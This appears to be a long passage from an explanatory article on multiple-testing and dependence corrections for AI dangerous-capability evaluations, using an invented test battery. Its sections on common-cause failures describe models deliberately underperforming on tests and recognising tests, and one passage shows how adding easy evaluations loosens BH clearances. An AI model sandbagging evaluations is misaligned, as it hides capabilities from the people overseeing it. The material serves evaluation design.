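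Holm's procedure also has two weighted forms, which *Weighted Holm Procedures* (Li and Guo, 2026) compares. In Holm's original version, the evaluator divides each p-value by its weight, sorts the hypotheses by the result, and compares each in turn with α divided by the total weight of the hypotheses not yet rejected. A later version sorts by the raw p-values. Li and Guo prove that the original rejects everything the later one does, under any dependence. In their example, with weights of 1, 2 and 3 and p-values of 0.01, 0.014 and 0.3, the original rejects two hypotheses and the later version rejects none. A plan that says only "weighted Holm" therefore may not determine which hypotheses are rejected.

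### Fixed sequences and graphs

In a fixed-sequence procedure, the designer orders the hypotheses before the test. The evaluator tests each in turn at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. With the order biology, cyber, AI research, the first two decisions pass. If AI research comes first, it fails at 0.0576 and the evaluator can clear nothing else, even if the other results are strong. The guarantee holds under any dependence between the tests, because an error can occur only if the evaluator rejects the first true null hypothesis in the order, which is tested at 5%. The method suits decisions with a natural order, such as when a second clearance would be useless without the first, but the battery's three decisions have no such order.

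Graphical procedures, which Bretz and colleagues introduced in 2009, include most of these as special cases. The exceptions are procedures based on the Simes test and the later version of weighted Holm, which Li and Guo place outside the original framework. The designer draws each hypothesis as a node and gives it a starting share of α. Arrows between nodes show what fraction of a hypothesis's share passes to each of the others if it is rejected. *graphMTP* (2026), which presents software for such designs, lists weighted Bonferroni, Holm and fixed-sequence procedures among those a graph can express.

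Write α_l for the current limit of hypothesis l and g_lk for the fraction it would pass to hypothesis k. After rejecting hypothesis j, the evaluator updates every remaining hypothesis:

α_l ← α_l + α_j × g_jl

g_lk ← (g_lk + g_lj × g_jk) / (1 − g_lj × g_jl)

The first line transfers the freed allowance. The second redirects the arrows that used to pass through j, and sets a fraction to zero if its denominator would be zero. *Graphical approaches for the control of generalised error rates* (2020) notes that the order of rejections does not affect the final decisions. *Gain-function optimisation of graphical multiple testing procedures for confirmatory clinical trials* (2026) states that the guarantee does not depend on how the results are related, because the graph is a shortcut for closed testing with weighted Bonferroni tests.

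A graphical procedure can keep the error limit for one decision fixed, where Holm would let it rise. Suppose biology and cyber start with shares of 0.0225 each and AI research with 0.005. If biology or cyber passes, its whole share goes to the other and none goes to AI research. If AI research passes, its share is split between biology and cyber. Biology passes because its p-value of 0.0078 is below 0.0225, and its share raises the limit for cyber to 0.045. Cyber then passes with a p-value of 0.0237, which would have failed against its starting share. The limit for AI research stays at 0.005 whatever the other results, so its false-clearance rate never exceeds 0.5%. The limits for biology and cyber can still rise, so a designer with a strict budget for those decisions too should stay with weighted Bonferroni.

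The FDA has issued guidance on such designs for drug developers. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, finalized in October 2022, covers the fixed-sequence method, gatekeeping strategies (in which one group of tests must succeed before the next begins) and graphical approaches, among other methods.

### The case for plain Bonferroni

Schultzberg (2026), one of the Spotify researchers behind the work on guardrail measurements, has since defended Bonferroni, the simplest method. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* accepts that Holm and Hommel are more powerful but argues that people who use them give up more than they realise.

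Holm's main drawback is that its confidence intervals are less informative. To match Bonferroni's correction over three decisions, the evaluator calculates each upper limit at 98.33% confidence instead of 95%. The highest success rate in each field is then below 9.0% for biology, 10.5% for cyber and 11.9% for AI research, and all three statements hold together with at least 95% confidence. A reader can compare these numbers with any threshold. Under Holm, the matching interval for a rejected hypothesis ends at the threshold that was tested. The evaluator could clear the model on cyber but report only that its rate is below 10%, which the clearance already implies.

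Schultzberg also points out that Bonferroni makes sample sizes easy to calculate, because the designer only replaces α with the smaller level. For the battery, a cut-off of 4 successes at a level of 1.67% needs 106 attempts. These six extra attempts per evaluation raise a harmless model's chance of avoiding all three measures from 46.8% to 72.5%, which recovers most of what Holm would have gained. Where extra attempts are easy to run, this is a strong argument for Bonferroni.

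To measure the loss of power in practice, Schultzberg applied several corrections to 1,296 past Spotify experiments, containing 1,840 comparisons, and counted only the success measurements as the family. Under Bonferroni, 23.1% of comparisons would have led to a release, compared with 27.7% under Holm or Hommel and 32.3% with no correction. Wrongly including the guardrails in the family reduced Holm's advantage over Bonferroni from 4.5 percentage points to 0.5, because measurements that could never justify a release took up places in the ranking. A designer should therefore decide which measurements belong in the family before comparing procedures.

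Nobody knows which of those product changes worked, so the extra releases under Holm may be good decisions or errors. Schultzberg also concedes that the case for Bonferroni weakens with eight or more success measurements, and recommends reducing their number. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities often can't do that, because if ten capabilities each trigger their own measure, dropping some of them leaves dangers untested.

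### What the false discovery rate promises

BH instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of rejections that are wrong, counted as zero when there are no rejections. The evaluator chooses a tolerated false discovery rate q and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. They then find the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most i × q/m, and reject that hypothesis and all those ranked before it. In the battery, C1 ranks fifth of five, so its limit at q = 10% is 0.10. Its p-value of 0.0576 is below that limit, so the evaluator rejects all five hypotheses and clears everything.

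BH clears one more evaluation than Holm here because its error limit is 10% rather than 5%. Both procedures would clear the same four evaluations at 5% and all five at 10%. But BH users commonly choose 10%, and a 10% expected share of errors among the cleared evaluations sounds milder than a 10% chance of clearing at least one wrongly.

The false discovery rate can be much lower than the risk that matters, which is the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. Suppose a model can automate AI research, the capability C1 tests for, but lacks the other four capabilities and passes those evaluations easily. Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) at 10% then tests C1 at a limit of 10%, as an uncorrected test would, so the chance of wrongly clearing the model may be as high as 10%. That clearance would be one of five, so the false discovery rate is a fifth of that chance, or at most 2%. Whole-number cut-offs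 reduce these figures to 5.8% and 1.2%.

As Goeman notes in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026), the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure run at level q controls the false discovery rate at π₀ × q, where π₀ is the proportion of null hypotheses that are true. If each null hypothesis is that a capability is dangerous, this bound shrinks when fewer capabilities in the battery are dangerous, even if the one that remains is the worst. Goeman also constructs a "closed" version of BH that never rejects fewer hypotheses and keeps the same guarantee under positive dependence. This version is more powerful, but its guarantee is no better suited to clearances.

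A developer can also make BH more lenient by adding evaluations that are easy to clear. Suppose the model succeeds 4 times in each of two evaluations and does well in the other three. At q = 5%, the evaluator clears it on none of them, because the two lowest p-values are both 0.0237, above the second-place limit of 0.02. If the developer then adds 20 evaluations in which the model always fails, the two borderline results rank 21st and 22nd of 25. The limit at 22nd place is 0.044, so the evaluator clears the model on both. BH's guarantee still holds because the 20 easy clearances make any wrong clearance a smaller share of the total. Under Bonferroni, adding the same 20 evaluations would lower every limit from 0.01 to 0.002.

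Schultzberg objects to BH for product releases on similar grounds. Control of the false discovery rate developed in genomics, where researchers test thousands of genes, expect many real effects and can tolerate some errors among them. Family-wise control suits cases in which each error has serious consequences. In Schultzberg's simulations with a single real effect among 10 to 1,000 hypotheses, BH at 5% made at least one false rejection 8.8% to 9.6% of the time. A clearance is more like a product release than a gene scan, and a false clearance does far more harm than a mistaken release.

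### Screening for behaviours

Controlling the false discovery rate suits the stage before a formal evaluation, when researchers search for behaviours worth testing. The null hypothesis is that the model lacks the behaviour, so a wrong rejection leads someone to investigate a pattern that does not exist. If researchers screen 200 candidate behaviours, Bonferroni at 5% requires a p-value of at most 0.00025 for each. With BH at q = 10%, the threshold is 0.01 if 20 candidates pass, and the researchers can expect about two of those 20 leads, at most, to be false. They lose some time on the false leads but catch many behaviours they would have missed with Bonferroni.

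Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this approach on generative models in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. They studied large language model agents that query a target model and report patterns in its behaviour. The patterns were harmless, such as the dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or the prompts for which it mostly draws right-handed people. The agents used five search strategies, from asking the target about itself to keeping a research log and following up leads, and none included a statistical test. The researchers then tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 fresh queries. Averaged over all tasks, the strategies had false discovery rates of about 0.4 to 0.95.

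Results varied widely around these averages. When agents asked the target about itself on the text tasks, they reported 7.5 patterns per run, of which about one held up. On the recipe task, one adaptive strategy had a false discovery rate of 0.08 with a Claude model as the agent and 0.83 with a Gemini model. An auditor cannot tell from such an agent's report whether its false discovery rate is low or high.

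To filter the reports, Madras and colleagues used e-BH, the counterpart of BH for e-values. With K hypotheses, the evaluator ranks the e-values from largest to smallest, writes E[k] for the kth largest, and finds the largest k for which

k × E[k] / K ≥ 1/α.

The evaluator then rejects the k hypotheses with the largest e-values. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below α under any dependence among the e-values, which ordinary BH does not guarantee. The difference matters in a search where candidate behaviours overlap.

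Under the earlier bet, the battery's e-values are about 917 for B2, 168 for A1, 31 for A2, 5.7 for B1 and 1.0 for C1. At α = 10%, e-BH requires the kth largest e-value to be at least 50/k. The third largest passes, since 31 exceeds 16.7, but the fourth and fifth fail, so e-BH clears three evaluations where BH cleared five. The 2025 paper *Bringing closure to FDR control* gives a closed version of e-BH that always clears at least as many evaluations, and here it would also clear B1.

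Madras and colleagues instead convert p-values into e-values with the formula κ × p^(κ − 1), where the designer fixes κ between 0 and 1 in advance. With κ = 0.5, the largest e-value in the battery is about 28 and e-BH clears no evaluations. With κ = 0.1, it clears two. Hartog and Lei warn that with fixed sample sizes the best e-values may be much less powerful than the best p-values.

The experiments showed the same loss of power. Half of each query budget was used to find patterns and half to test them with fresh queries. e-BH brought average false discovery rates down to roughly the 10% target, but true discoveries fell by 36% on average. On some image tasks the false discovery rate stayed well above the target, at up to 29%, perhaps because some reported patterns were too vague to test properly.

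Part of this loss arises because e-BH needs the number of hypotheses in advance. If researchers allow for 100 and test only 40, each hypothesis needs 2.5 times as much evidence as it would if they had allowed for 40. The proposed alternative, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. In each round, the agent picks a behaviour, sends a batch of queries, calculates a p-value, converts it into an e-value and multiplies it into that behaviour's running total. When the budget runs out, e-BH selects the discoveries.

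Using the observed number is risky, because an agent that sees its results could stop adding hypotheses when luck is on its side. DISCO therefore freezes a behaviour once its total reaches a preset ceiling or it has had a preset number of rounds. When choosing what to test next, the agent also sees only the broad range in which each total lies. The basic guarantee is

false discovery rate ≤ α × E_A + K̄ × P_H,

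where E_A bounds the expected total of an absent behaviour that never reaches the ceiling, P_H is the chance that an absent behaviour does reach it, and K̄ is the largest number of behaviours the search could test. For a 5% target, typical settings give bounds between 4.6% and 11%, and the designer can lower α to make up the difference. The experiments mostly relied on a tighter bound calculated after each run, which Madras and colleagues expect to hold about 97% of the time.

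On the text tasks, DISCO found 7.1 patterns per run that held up, compared with 3.0 for the best of the original strategies combined with e-BH. On one image task, about mirror symmetry, it found only one. A simpler rule, accepting any behaviour once its e-value reached 10, did slightly better than DISCO on the text tasks and had hardly any false discoveries. But that rule does not guarantee control of the false discovery rate, which exceeded the target in a synthetic test with rarer behaviours.

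For safety work, the 36% loss deserves at least as much attention as the false discoveries. Neither e-BH nor DISCO limits the chance of missing a behaviour, and a missed sign of sabotage could do far more harm than a wasted investigation. Researchers can set a looser α for the whole search, or follow up every candidate that would be severe if real, whatever its e-value. A candidate that fails the screen has not been ruled out.

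## When results are not independent

The calculations so far have treated the 100 attempts in each evaluation as independent, and most have also treated the five evaluations as independent. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, separate evaluations may share tasks or a grader, and a single fault, such as poor tools, can lower every score. Corrections for multiple tests help only with dependence between evaluations. None of them fixes the problems caused by repeated tasks and shared faults, which can cause larger errors.

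### Repeated attempts at one task

Suppose A1 consists of 10 tasks and the model attempts each one 10 times. Some tasks will suit the model better than others, so an attempt at a task the model has already solved is more likely to succeed than an attempt at a new one. Let ρ be the correlation between two attempts at the same task, p the average success rate over the pool of tasks, and m the number of attempts at each task. Each attempt has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of attempts at the same task adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Every one of the n attempts has m − 1 partners, so the variance of the total number of successes is

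n × p(1 − p) + n(m − 1) × ρp(1 − p) = n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent attempts that would provide the same precision. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 100 attempts provide as much precision as about 18 independent ones. If all 100 fail, the earlier formula for a test with no successes rules out success rates above about 15%, whereas 100 independent failures would rule out rates above 3%.

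The table shows the same 100 attempts divided among different numbers of tasks, with ρ = 0.5 throughout. The last column is the chance that A1's usual cut-off of 4 successes clears a model whose true success rate is 10%. The calculation assumes that success rates vary between tasks according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

| Tasks × attempts at each | Design effect | Worth in independent attempts | Upper limit after no successes | False clearance at a true rate of 10% |
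|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 1 | 100 | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 50 × 2 | 1.5 | 67 | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 × 5 | 3 | 33 | 8.6% | 14% |
| 10 × 10 | 5.5 | 18 | 15% | 25% |
| 5 × 20 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 27% | 39% |

With ten tasks, the real false-clearance rate is ten times the stated one. More attempts at the same tasks would barely help, because as m grows, the equivalent number of independent attempts approaches the number of tasks divided by ρ. For ten tasks that limit is 20, and ten attempts at each task already give the equivalent of 18. A designer with 100 attempts should therefore spread them over as many tasks as possible.

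The 15% limit is an approximation because the design effect describes only the variance, while the chance of seeing no successes also depends on how the rates are distributed across tasks. If the model can solve some tasks about half the time and the rest never, the exact limit is 14.9%. Under the beta distribution, it is just under 10%. An evaluator can't tell from 100 failures which pattern is right, so a cautious one should use the higher limit.

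A clearance is a claim about the pool from which the designer drew the ten tasks, because an attacker will not choose from those ten. The evaluator therefore has to account for ρ. If the claim covered only the ten tasks, the evaluator could ignore ρ and the ordinary exact test would keep its guarantee.

### How strong the correlation is

Correlations can be higher than 0.5 in practice. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran six fairly small models five times each on nine question benchmarks and found a median correlation of about 0.75 between answers to the same question. At that correlation, ten tasks with ten attempts each provide as much information as 13 independent attempts, and observing no successes would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 21%.

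These benchmarks contain short questions, and long agent tasks may behave differently, though there is some evidence that the correlation can be high there too. *HiBayES*, an undated post from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that models solved some tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for agents, either every time or never. Researchers at Princeton point out in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that an accuracy score cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails different tasks on each run. They ran each task five times to tell the two apart. The first agent would have a high ρ and the second a low one, so the designer can estimate ρ for planning from a pilot with a few attempts per task. The pilot needs a model that sometimes succeeds, since a model that always fails provides no information about ρ.

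Different tasks can also be correlated if they are variants of one template or use the same code base. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a standard remedy from the social sciences to this problem. The evaluator groups related questions into clusters and calculates

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × the sum, over all pairs of different questions in the same cluster, of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

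where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If related questions tend to score above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which puts each mathematics problem in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The design effect is the square of this ratio, so DROP's questions gave about as much information as one-ninth as many independent questions. With ten questions per cluster, MGSM's ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28.

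In A1, clustering the standard error by task can change the result even when the number of successes stays the same. If the model succeeds 4 times, each on a different task, the clustered standard error is 1.6 percentage points and the one-sided 95% upper limit is 6.6%. If all 4 successes come from one task, the standard error is 3.8 points and the limit is 10.3%, which is too high to clear the model. A single task the model can do suggests that the pool contains others it can do.

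Clustered standard errors still rely on a normal approximation, which fails when the success rate is near zero, and ten clusters are too few to estimate reliably how much clusters vary. For a clearance, the simplest safe method is to count each task once, as a success if any attempt succeeds, and apply the exact test to the tasks. The threshold then has to refer to the share of tasks the model can solve within ten attempts. With 10 tasks and no successes, the upper limit on that share is 26%.

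### Mixed and hierarchical models

An evaluator can also model the differences between tasks directly. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) typically takes the form

log-odds of success on task j = μ + uⱼ,

where μ is the model's overall level and uⱼ is the easiness of task j, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A large σ means that success depends mostly on the task, and repeated attempts at the same task then add little.

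*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in February by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3, recommends such models. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Evaluators often confuse the two. A clearance requires an estimate of generalized accuracy, because the clearance concerns the pool of tasks.

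Keller and colleagues tested the approach in simulations and on 22 frontier models with three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, the usual error bars around a simple average are too wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own questions) but valid for generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider population of questions). Running more trials per question narrows the valid interval, and a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) narrows it further while giving similar accuracy estimates. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The GLMM's improvement depends on extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check.

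The models also show where the variation comes from. The tested systems averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy tasks, performance on the table tasks varied more between questions but less between attempts at the same question. This means ρ was higher for the tables, so an evaluator would learn less from repeated attempts there.

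HiBayES, the UK institute's Bayesian version, adds further levels by grouping attempts within tasks, tasks within domains, and domains within a model's overall performance. It estimates the levels together through partial pooling, which pulls a noisy estimate for one group towards the average of all groups. The institute says this suits small data sets, which matters because one agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. The same structure works for human subjects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, pooled five tasks and gave each participant a skill term, because a skilled participant is likely to do better on all five.

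Pooling can greatly improve estimates from few attempts. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a shared distribution of success rates across tasks and uses it to predict performance over 60 attempts per task from 5. This reduced the average error on three data sets from 13–15 percentage points to 1.4–6.6. For quantities that needed no more attempts than the researchers had run, the simple calculation did better on two of the three data sets. The method could help an evaluator judge what a persistent attacker might achieve.

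For a clearance, pooling across capabilities can hide the result that matters. Suppose the model succeeds 10 times in 100 on C1 and about 2% of the time everywhere else. If the pooled model gives the 2% average as much weight as 50 attempts, the estimate for C1 falls from 10% to 7.3%. This would be reasonable if C1's result were probably a fluke, but a model with a single dangerous capability would produce the same pattern. The institute says HiBayES can compare many models or benchmarks without statistical adjustments. Partial pooling reduces the number of extreme estimates, but it does not guarantee a maximum false-clearance rate for each capability. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a related paper from the institute, generally recommends separate groups for every factor that may affect performance and warns that broad groups may hide differences. The battery's designer should pool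 tasks within A1 but not pool A1 with C1.

The result also depends on the prior when successes are rare. A run of 100 failures is about as consistent with a model that is weak on every task as with one that can solve a few tasks the test happened to miss. The evaluator's assumption about σ then largely determines the upper limit, so the evaluator should report how the limit changes under other assumptions.

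None of these methods corrects for a badly chosen pool. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that both Miller's method and HiBayES implicitly assume that the data represent how people will use the system, without modelling that use. These methods also do not replace a correction for multiple tests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a separate term for each prompt to handle repeated observations, then applies BH across its main tests.

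### Evaluations that share tasks or ability

Sound p-values from different evaluations can be independent even when the capabilities are related. A model that is good at biology may well be good at cyber attack, but for one fixed model, fresh attempts at separate, randomly chosen tasks give independent results. Shared general ability instead affects the prior probability that a model has several dangerous capabilities at once. If each of the three fields has a 20% chance of containing a dangerous capability, the chance of at least one is 48.8% when they occur independently but only 20% when they always occur together. The expected number of false clearances is the same in both cases, but in the second they would tend to involve the same models.

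Results become dependent when evaluations share something that varies by chance. If A1 and A2 use the same tasks, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. In the drug trial that Nguyen and colleagues simulated, a shared control group made false positives cluster, although their average number barely changed.

The effect of correlated results depends on the decision rule. When both A1 and A2 must clear, the 5% limit still holds, but the chance that a model at the threshold on both tests passes both rises from 0.06% if the results are independent to as much as 2.4% if they always agree. When any one clearance is enough, agreement between tests reduces the error. For five tests at 5%, the chance of at least one error falls from 22.6% if they are independent to 5% if they always err together.

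Bonferroni, Holm and e-BH allow any dependence between tests, while Hochberg, Hommel and BH need independence or a form of positive dependence. Positive dependence roughly means that a small p-value on one test does not make small p-values on the others less likely. Without it, BH's limit on the false discovery rate for five tests rises by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or 2.28, so a nominal 10% becomes 22.8%. Sharing tasks will usually create positive dependence, but the designer would still have to show this for the battery.

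### What resampling gains

The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst possible dependence, so it is stricter than necessary when results are positively related. If five normally distributed test statistics have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the designer could test each at about 1.3% instead of 1% and still keep the overall error rate at 5%. Resampling methods use the data to estimate how far the threshold for each test can be raised.

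An evaluator can use the Westfall–Young procedure to compare several models on the same questions. If two models are equally good, swapping their scores on a question makes no difference on average. A computer makes such swaps at random over thousands of rounds. In each round, it recalculates every comparison from the same shuffled data, which preserves the correlations, and records the most extreme result. An observed difference is significant if few rounds produced a result at least as extreme. After the first rejection, the computer repeats the comparison with only the remaining hypotheses, much as the limit relaxes in Holm's procedure. The Romano–Wolf procedure uses similar steps, here with a bootstrap instead of swaps.

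Arawjo tested eleven strategies, including no correction, in simulated comparisons of 3 to 20 systems. In each comparison, all systems answered the same set of 15 to 1,000 questions, and the simulated scores were pass/fail, continuous or on a five-point scale. Arawjo ran each setting 500 times, with a target family-wise error rate of 5%. The table shows average results for five of the strategies. Power here is the chance that the test distinguishes the truly best system from every other system.

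| Procedure | Error rate, pass/fail | Power, pass/fail | Error rate, continuous | Power, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |

Compared with Holm, the resampling methods had error rates closer to the allowed limit but only about one percentage point more power. Shaffer's procedure gained as much power without resampling, by using logical links between comparisons. For example, if system A differs from system B, then system C cannot equal both.

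Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 questions or more and Shaffer for fewer. On real benchmark data with 10 questions, Romano–Wolf's error rate was 7.8%. Westfall–Young ran far more slowly, and its error rate reached 6.9% for pass/fail scores with 50 questions. Even with 30 or more questions, Arawjo recommends Shaffer for all comparisons if any system has fewer than 5 cases of its rarer outcome, because Romano–Wolf's worst-case error rate can rise.

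Every clearance in the invented battery falls under that exception, since A1 clears a model only at 4 successes or fewer. The simulations also compared systems with one another, whereas a clearance compares one model with a fixed threshold. Without a second system's scores to swap, the evaluator would have to simulate a model at the threshold and assume how its results are related. Shaffer's procedure is the same as Holm's here, because having one dangerous capability does not logically imply anything about the others. Holm's procedure therefore remains the sensible choice for the battery. Resampling is more useful for comparing a new model with several older ones on a few hundred shared questions.

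### Shared automatic graders

Many evaluators use a language model to grade answers, often the same one for several evaluations. Suppose the grader misses half of all real successes. A model with a true success rate of 10% then appears to have a rate of 5%, and A1 clears it 44% of the time. If the same grader scores A2, both tests clear a model at the threshold on each 19% of the time, compared with 0.06% under accurate grading. This happens even when the attempts are independent.

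Arawjo ran nine common statistical tests on uncorrected grades. In simulations with no real difference between the groups, the tests gave false positives about 15% to 17% of the time on average, against a nominal 5%. With real graders, the false positive rates ranged from 57% to 97%, although this was a deliberately harsh check in which a different grader scored each group.

Close agreement with human graders did not prevent false positives. On five-point scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. A likely reason is that a grader with a small consistent bias and little random noise agrees well with people, but the low noise makes the bias look statistically significant. For pass/fail grades, closer agreement did reduce the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a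 Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement that allows for chance).

As a remedy, Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference. People grade a random subset of the answers, and the researcher uses the differences between their grades and the automatic ones to correct the average over the full set. The final interval includes the uncertainty of that correction. In the same simulations, average false-positive rates fell to between 4.4% and 5.3%. Arawjo advises at least 30 human grades per group, drawn at random and not used to tune the automatic grader.

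The saving in human work can be modest. If the squared correlation between human and automatic grades is r², N_h people's grades combined with N automatic ones are worth about

N_h / [1 − r² × (1 − N_h/N)]

human grades. With 30 human grades among 300 answers and r² = 0.4, the result is 47, so the grader adds the equivalent of 17. For a test as short as A1, the subset would also contain too few real successes to show how often the grader misses them. Thirty attempts by a model at the threshold would include about three. Arawjo considers the mixed design worthwhile only when there are too many answers to grade by hand, and people can read 100 transcripts.

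### A fault that lowers every score

A single fault can make every evaluation understate what the model can do. Examples include a grader that misses successes, weak elicitation, a test environment in which a needed tool silently fails, and a model that deliberately does badly. Engineers who design backup systems call the result a common-cause failure, as when two pumps fail together because they share a power supply.

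Let γ be the probability that such a fault hides a dangerous capability in every test. When it does, assume the model fails every attempt and is certain to pass. Otherwise, k independent tests each clear it wrongly with probability α. The chance that all of them clear the dangerous model is then

γ + (1 − γ) × α^k.

With γ = 10% and the battery's actual error rate of 2.4%, the total error rate is 12.1% with one test, 10.05% with two, and 10.00% with ten. Reducing α to 0.1% or multiplying the attempts by a hundred leaves the total at 10% or above. Only an α so strict that even a model with no successes fails would avoid this floor, and the evaluator could then never clear any model.

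This floor can rule out a clearance under the cost rule. For C1, with a 20% prior and a false clearance 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the evidence had to reduce the odds of danger to 0.08 times their starting value. If a dangerous model passes at least 10% of the time because of hidden faults, no series of passes can reduce the odds below 0.10 times their starting value, so the developer would have to apply the measure even after a perfect record. If a false clearance were 1000 times as bad as a false alarm, γ would have to be below 0.4%, which is far harder to achieve than any of the sample sizes calculated so far.

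Some published benchmarks have faults of this kind. The Princeton researchers found that grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, distorted their measure of how well agents judge their own chances of success. When they used only tasks with verified grading, scores on that measure improved for almost all agents.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to find. Published measurements suggest that frontier models can often tell a test from ordinary use, though how often varies with the model and the realism of the test. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily underperform, but it has one less obstacle to doing so. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected, so an evaluator can't assume that γ is zero, though the finding does not show how often a model would do this unprompted.

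### Lowering the floor

More tests help only if they are likely to fail for different reasons. If two teams build their tools separately, and each has an independent 10% chance of missing the capability, the chance that both miss it is 1%. Full independence is unlikely, because the teams may read the same papers and will test the same model. If 4 of the 10 percentage points come from causes that would make every team miss the capability, the chance that both miss it is about 4.4%. Adding the second team therefore more than halves the chance of a miss, but adding a third would reduce it only to about 4%. The developer also has to require clearance from every team, since choosing the most favourable result would discard the benefit.

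Using different kinds of evidence can remove sources of error that all automated tests share. A trial with human novices does not rely on the evaluator's agent software, and the participants may find ways of using the model that the software's designers missed. The trial still relies on the model's cooperation. To address deliberate underperformance, the evaluator needs evidence that the model has less control over, such as further training on similar tasks, measurements of its internal activity, or the abilities of comparable models. Each kind of evidence can also be wrong, and the evaluator should ask what single event could make all of them wrong before multiplying their error probabilities.

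The reference model with a known capability that Kaur recommends is a positive control, which checks whether the set-up works. Suppose the 10% consists of a 6% chance of a broken set-up and a 4% chance that the model holds back. If the control exposes nine in ten broken set-ups, only 0.6 of the 6 points remain after it succeeds, and the chance of a hidden capability falls to about 4.9%. Given enough attempts, this would be low enough to clear C1 at a cost ratio of 1:50, but not at 1:1000. The control works best when it uses the same tools, environment and grader on the same day. An easier set of tasks would leave the difficult parts of the environment unchecked.

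The evaluator can also include tasks that the model has solved elsewhere. Failure on these would suggest that the environment is faulty or that the model is holding back on all tasks. This check would not detect a model that holds back only on the dangerous tasks.

The value of γ is the least well-supported number in the calculation, and the 10% used here is invented, like the rest of the battery. Evaluators could start to estimate γ by recording how often later work, such as a test with better scaffolding, overturns an earlier clearance. This record would give only a lower bound, because it would miss any capability that nobody has yet elicited.

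## Stopping early, adding trials and retesting new versions

The tests described so far use a fixed number of attempts, and the evaluator looks at the results once. In practice, evaluators watch the scores arrive and may want to stop once the answer looks obvious, or add attempts when it is borderline. The developer then changes the model, and the evaluator runs all the tests again. Each of these steps gives a dangerous model another chance to pass.

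### What extra looks and reruns cost

If the sum of the results is normally distributed, an evaluator who runs a two-sided 5% test after each fifth of the data has about a 14% chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis at least once. An evaluator who runs up to three independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous AI model, and stops at the first that clears it has almost the same chance of error, 14.3% (1 − 0.95³).

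To calculate the effect in A1, suppose the evaluator checks the exact p-value after every attempt and clears the model once the p-value falls to 5%. The earliest this can happen is attempt 29 with no successes, attempt 46 with one, and so on through the shortest tests in the earlier table, each of which has an error rate of at most 5%. An evaluator who stops at the first of these tests the model passes will clear a model at the threshold 11.5% of the time, nearly five times the 2.4% for a single check at 100 attempts. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that continuous checking with no limit on the number of attempts is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

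The error rate in the original plan also no longer applies if the tester reaches the planned end of a test without the required significance and continues testing. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on driver assistance and automated driving, calls this optional stopping.

Reruns don't have to raise the false-clearance rate if the designer plans them in advance and lowers the cut-off to compensate. Suppose the plan for A1 allows up to three runs of 100 fresh attempts, and any run with at most 3 successes clears the model. A model at the threshold then clears 2.3% of the time, about as often as in the single run with a cut-off of 4. A harmless model clears 99.7% of the time, up from 94.9% in the single run, and needs only about 116 attempts on average because the first run usually clears it. If the cut-off stayed at 4, the same three runs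 would clear a model at the threshold 6.9% of the time.

### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s Abraham Wald worked out a test that allows a look after every attempt. His sequential probability ratio test compares two success rates, here the 10% threshold rate p0 and the 2% rate p1 of a harmless model. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the running score after n attempts with S successes as

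L = S × ln(p1/p0) + (n − S) × ln[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)].

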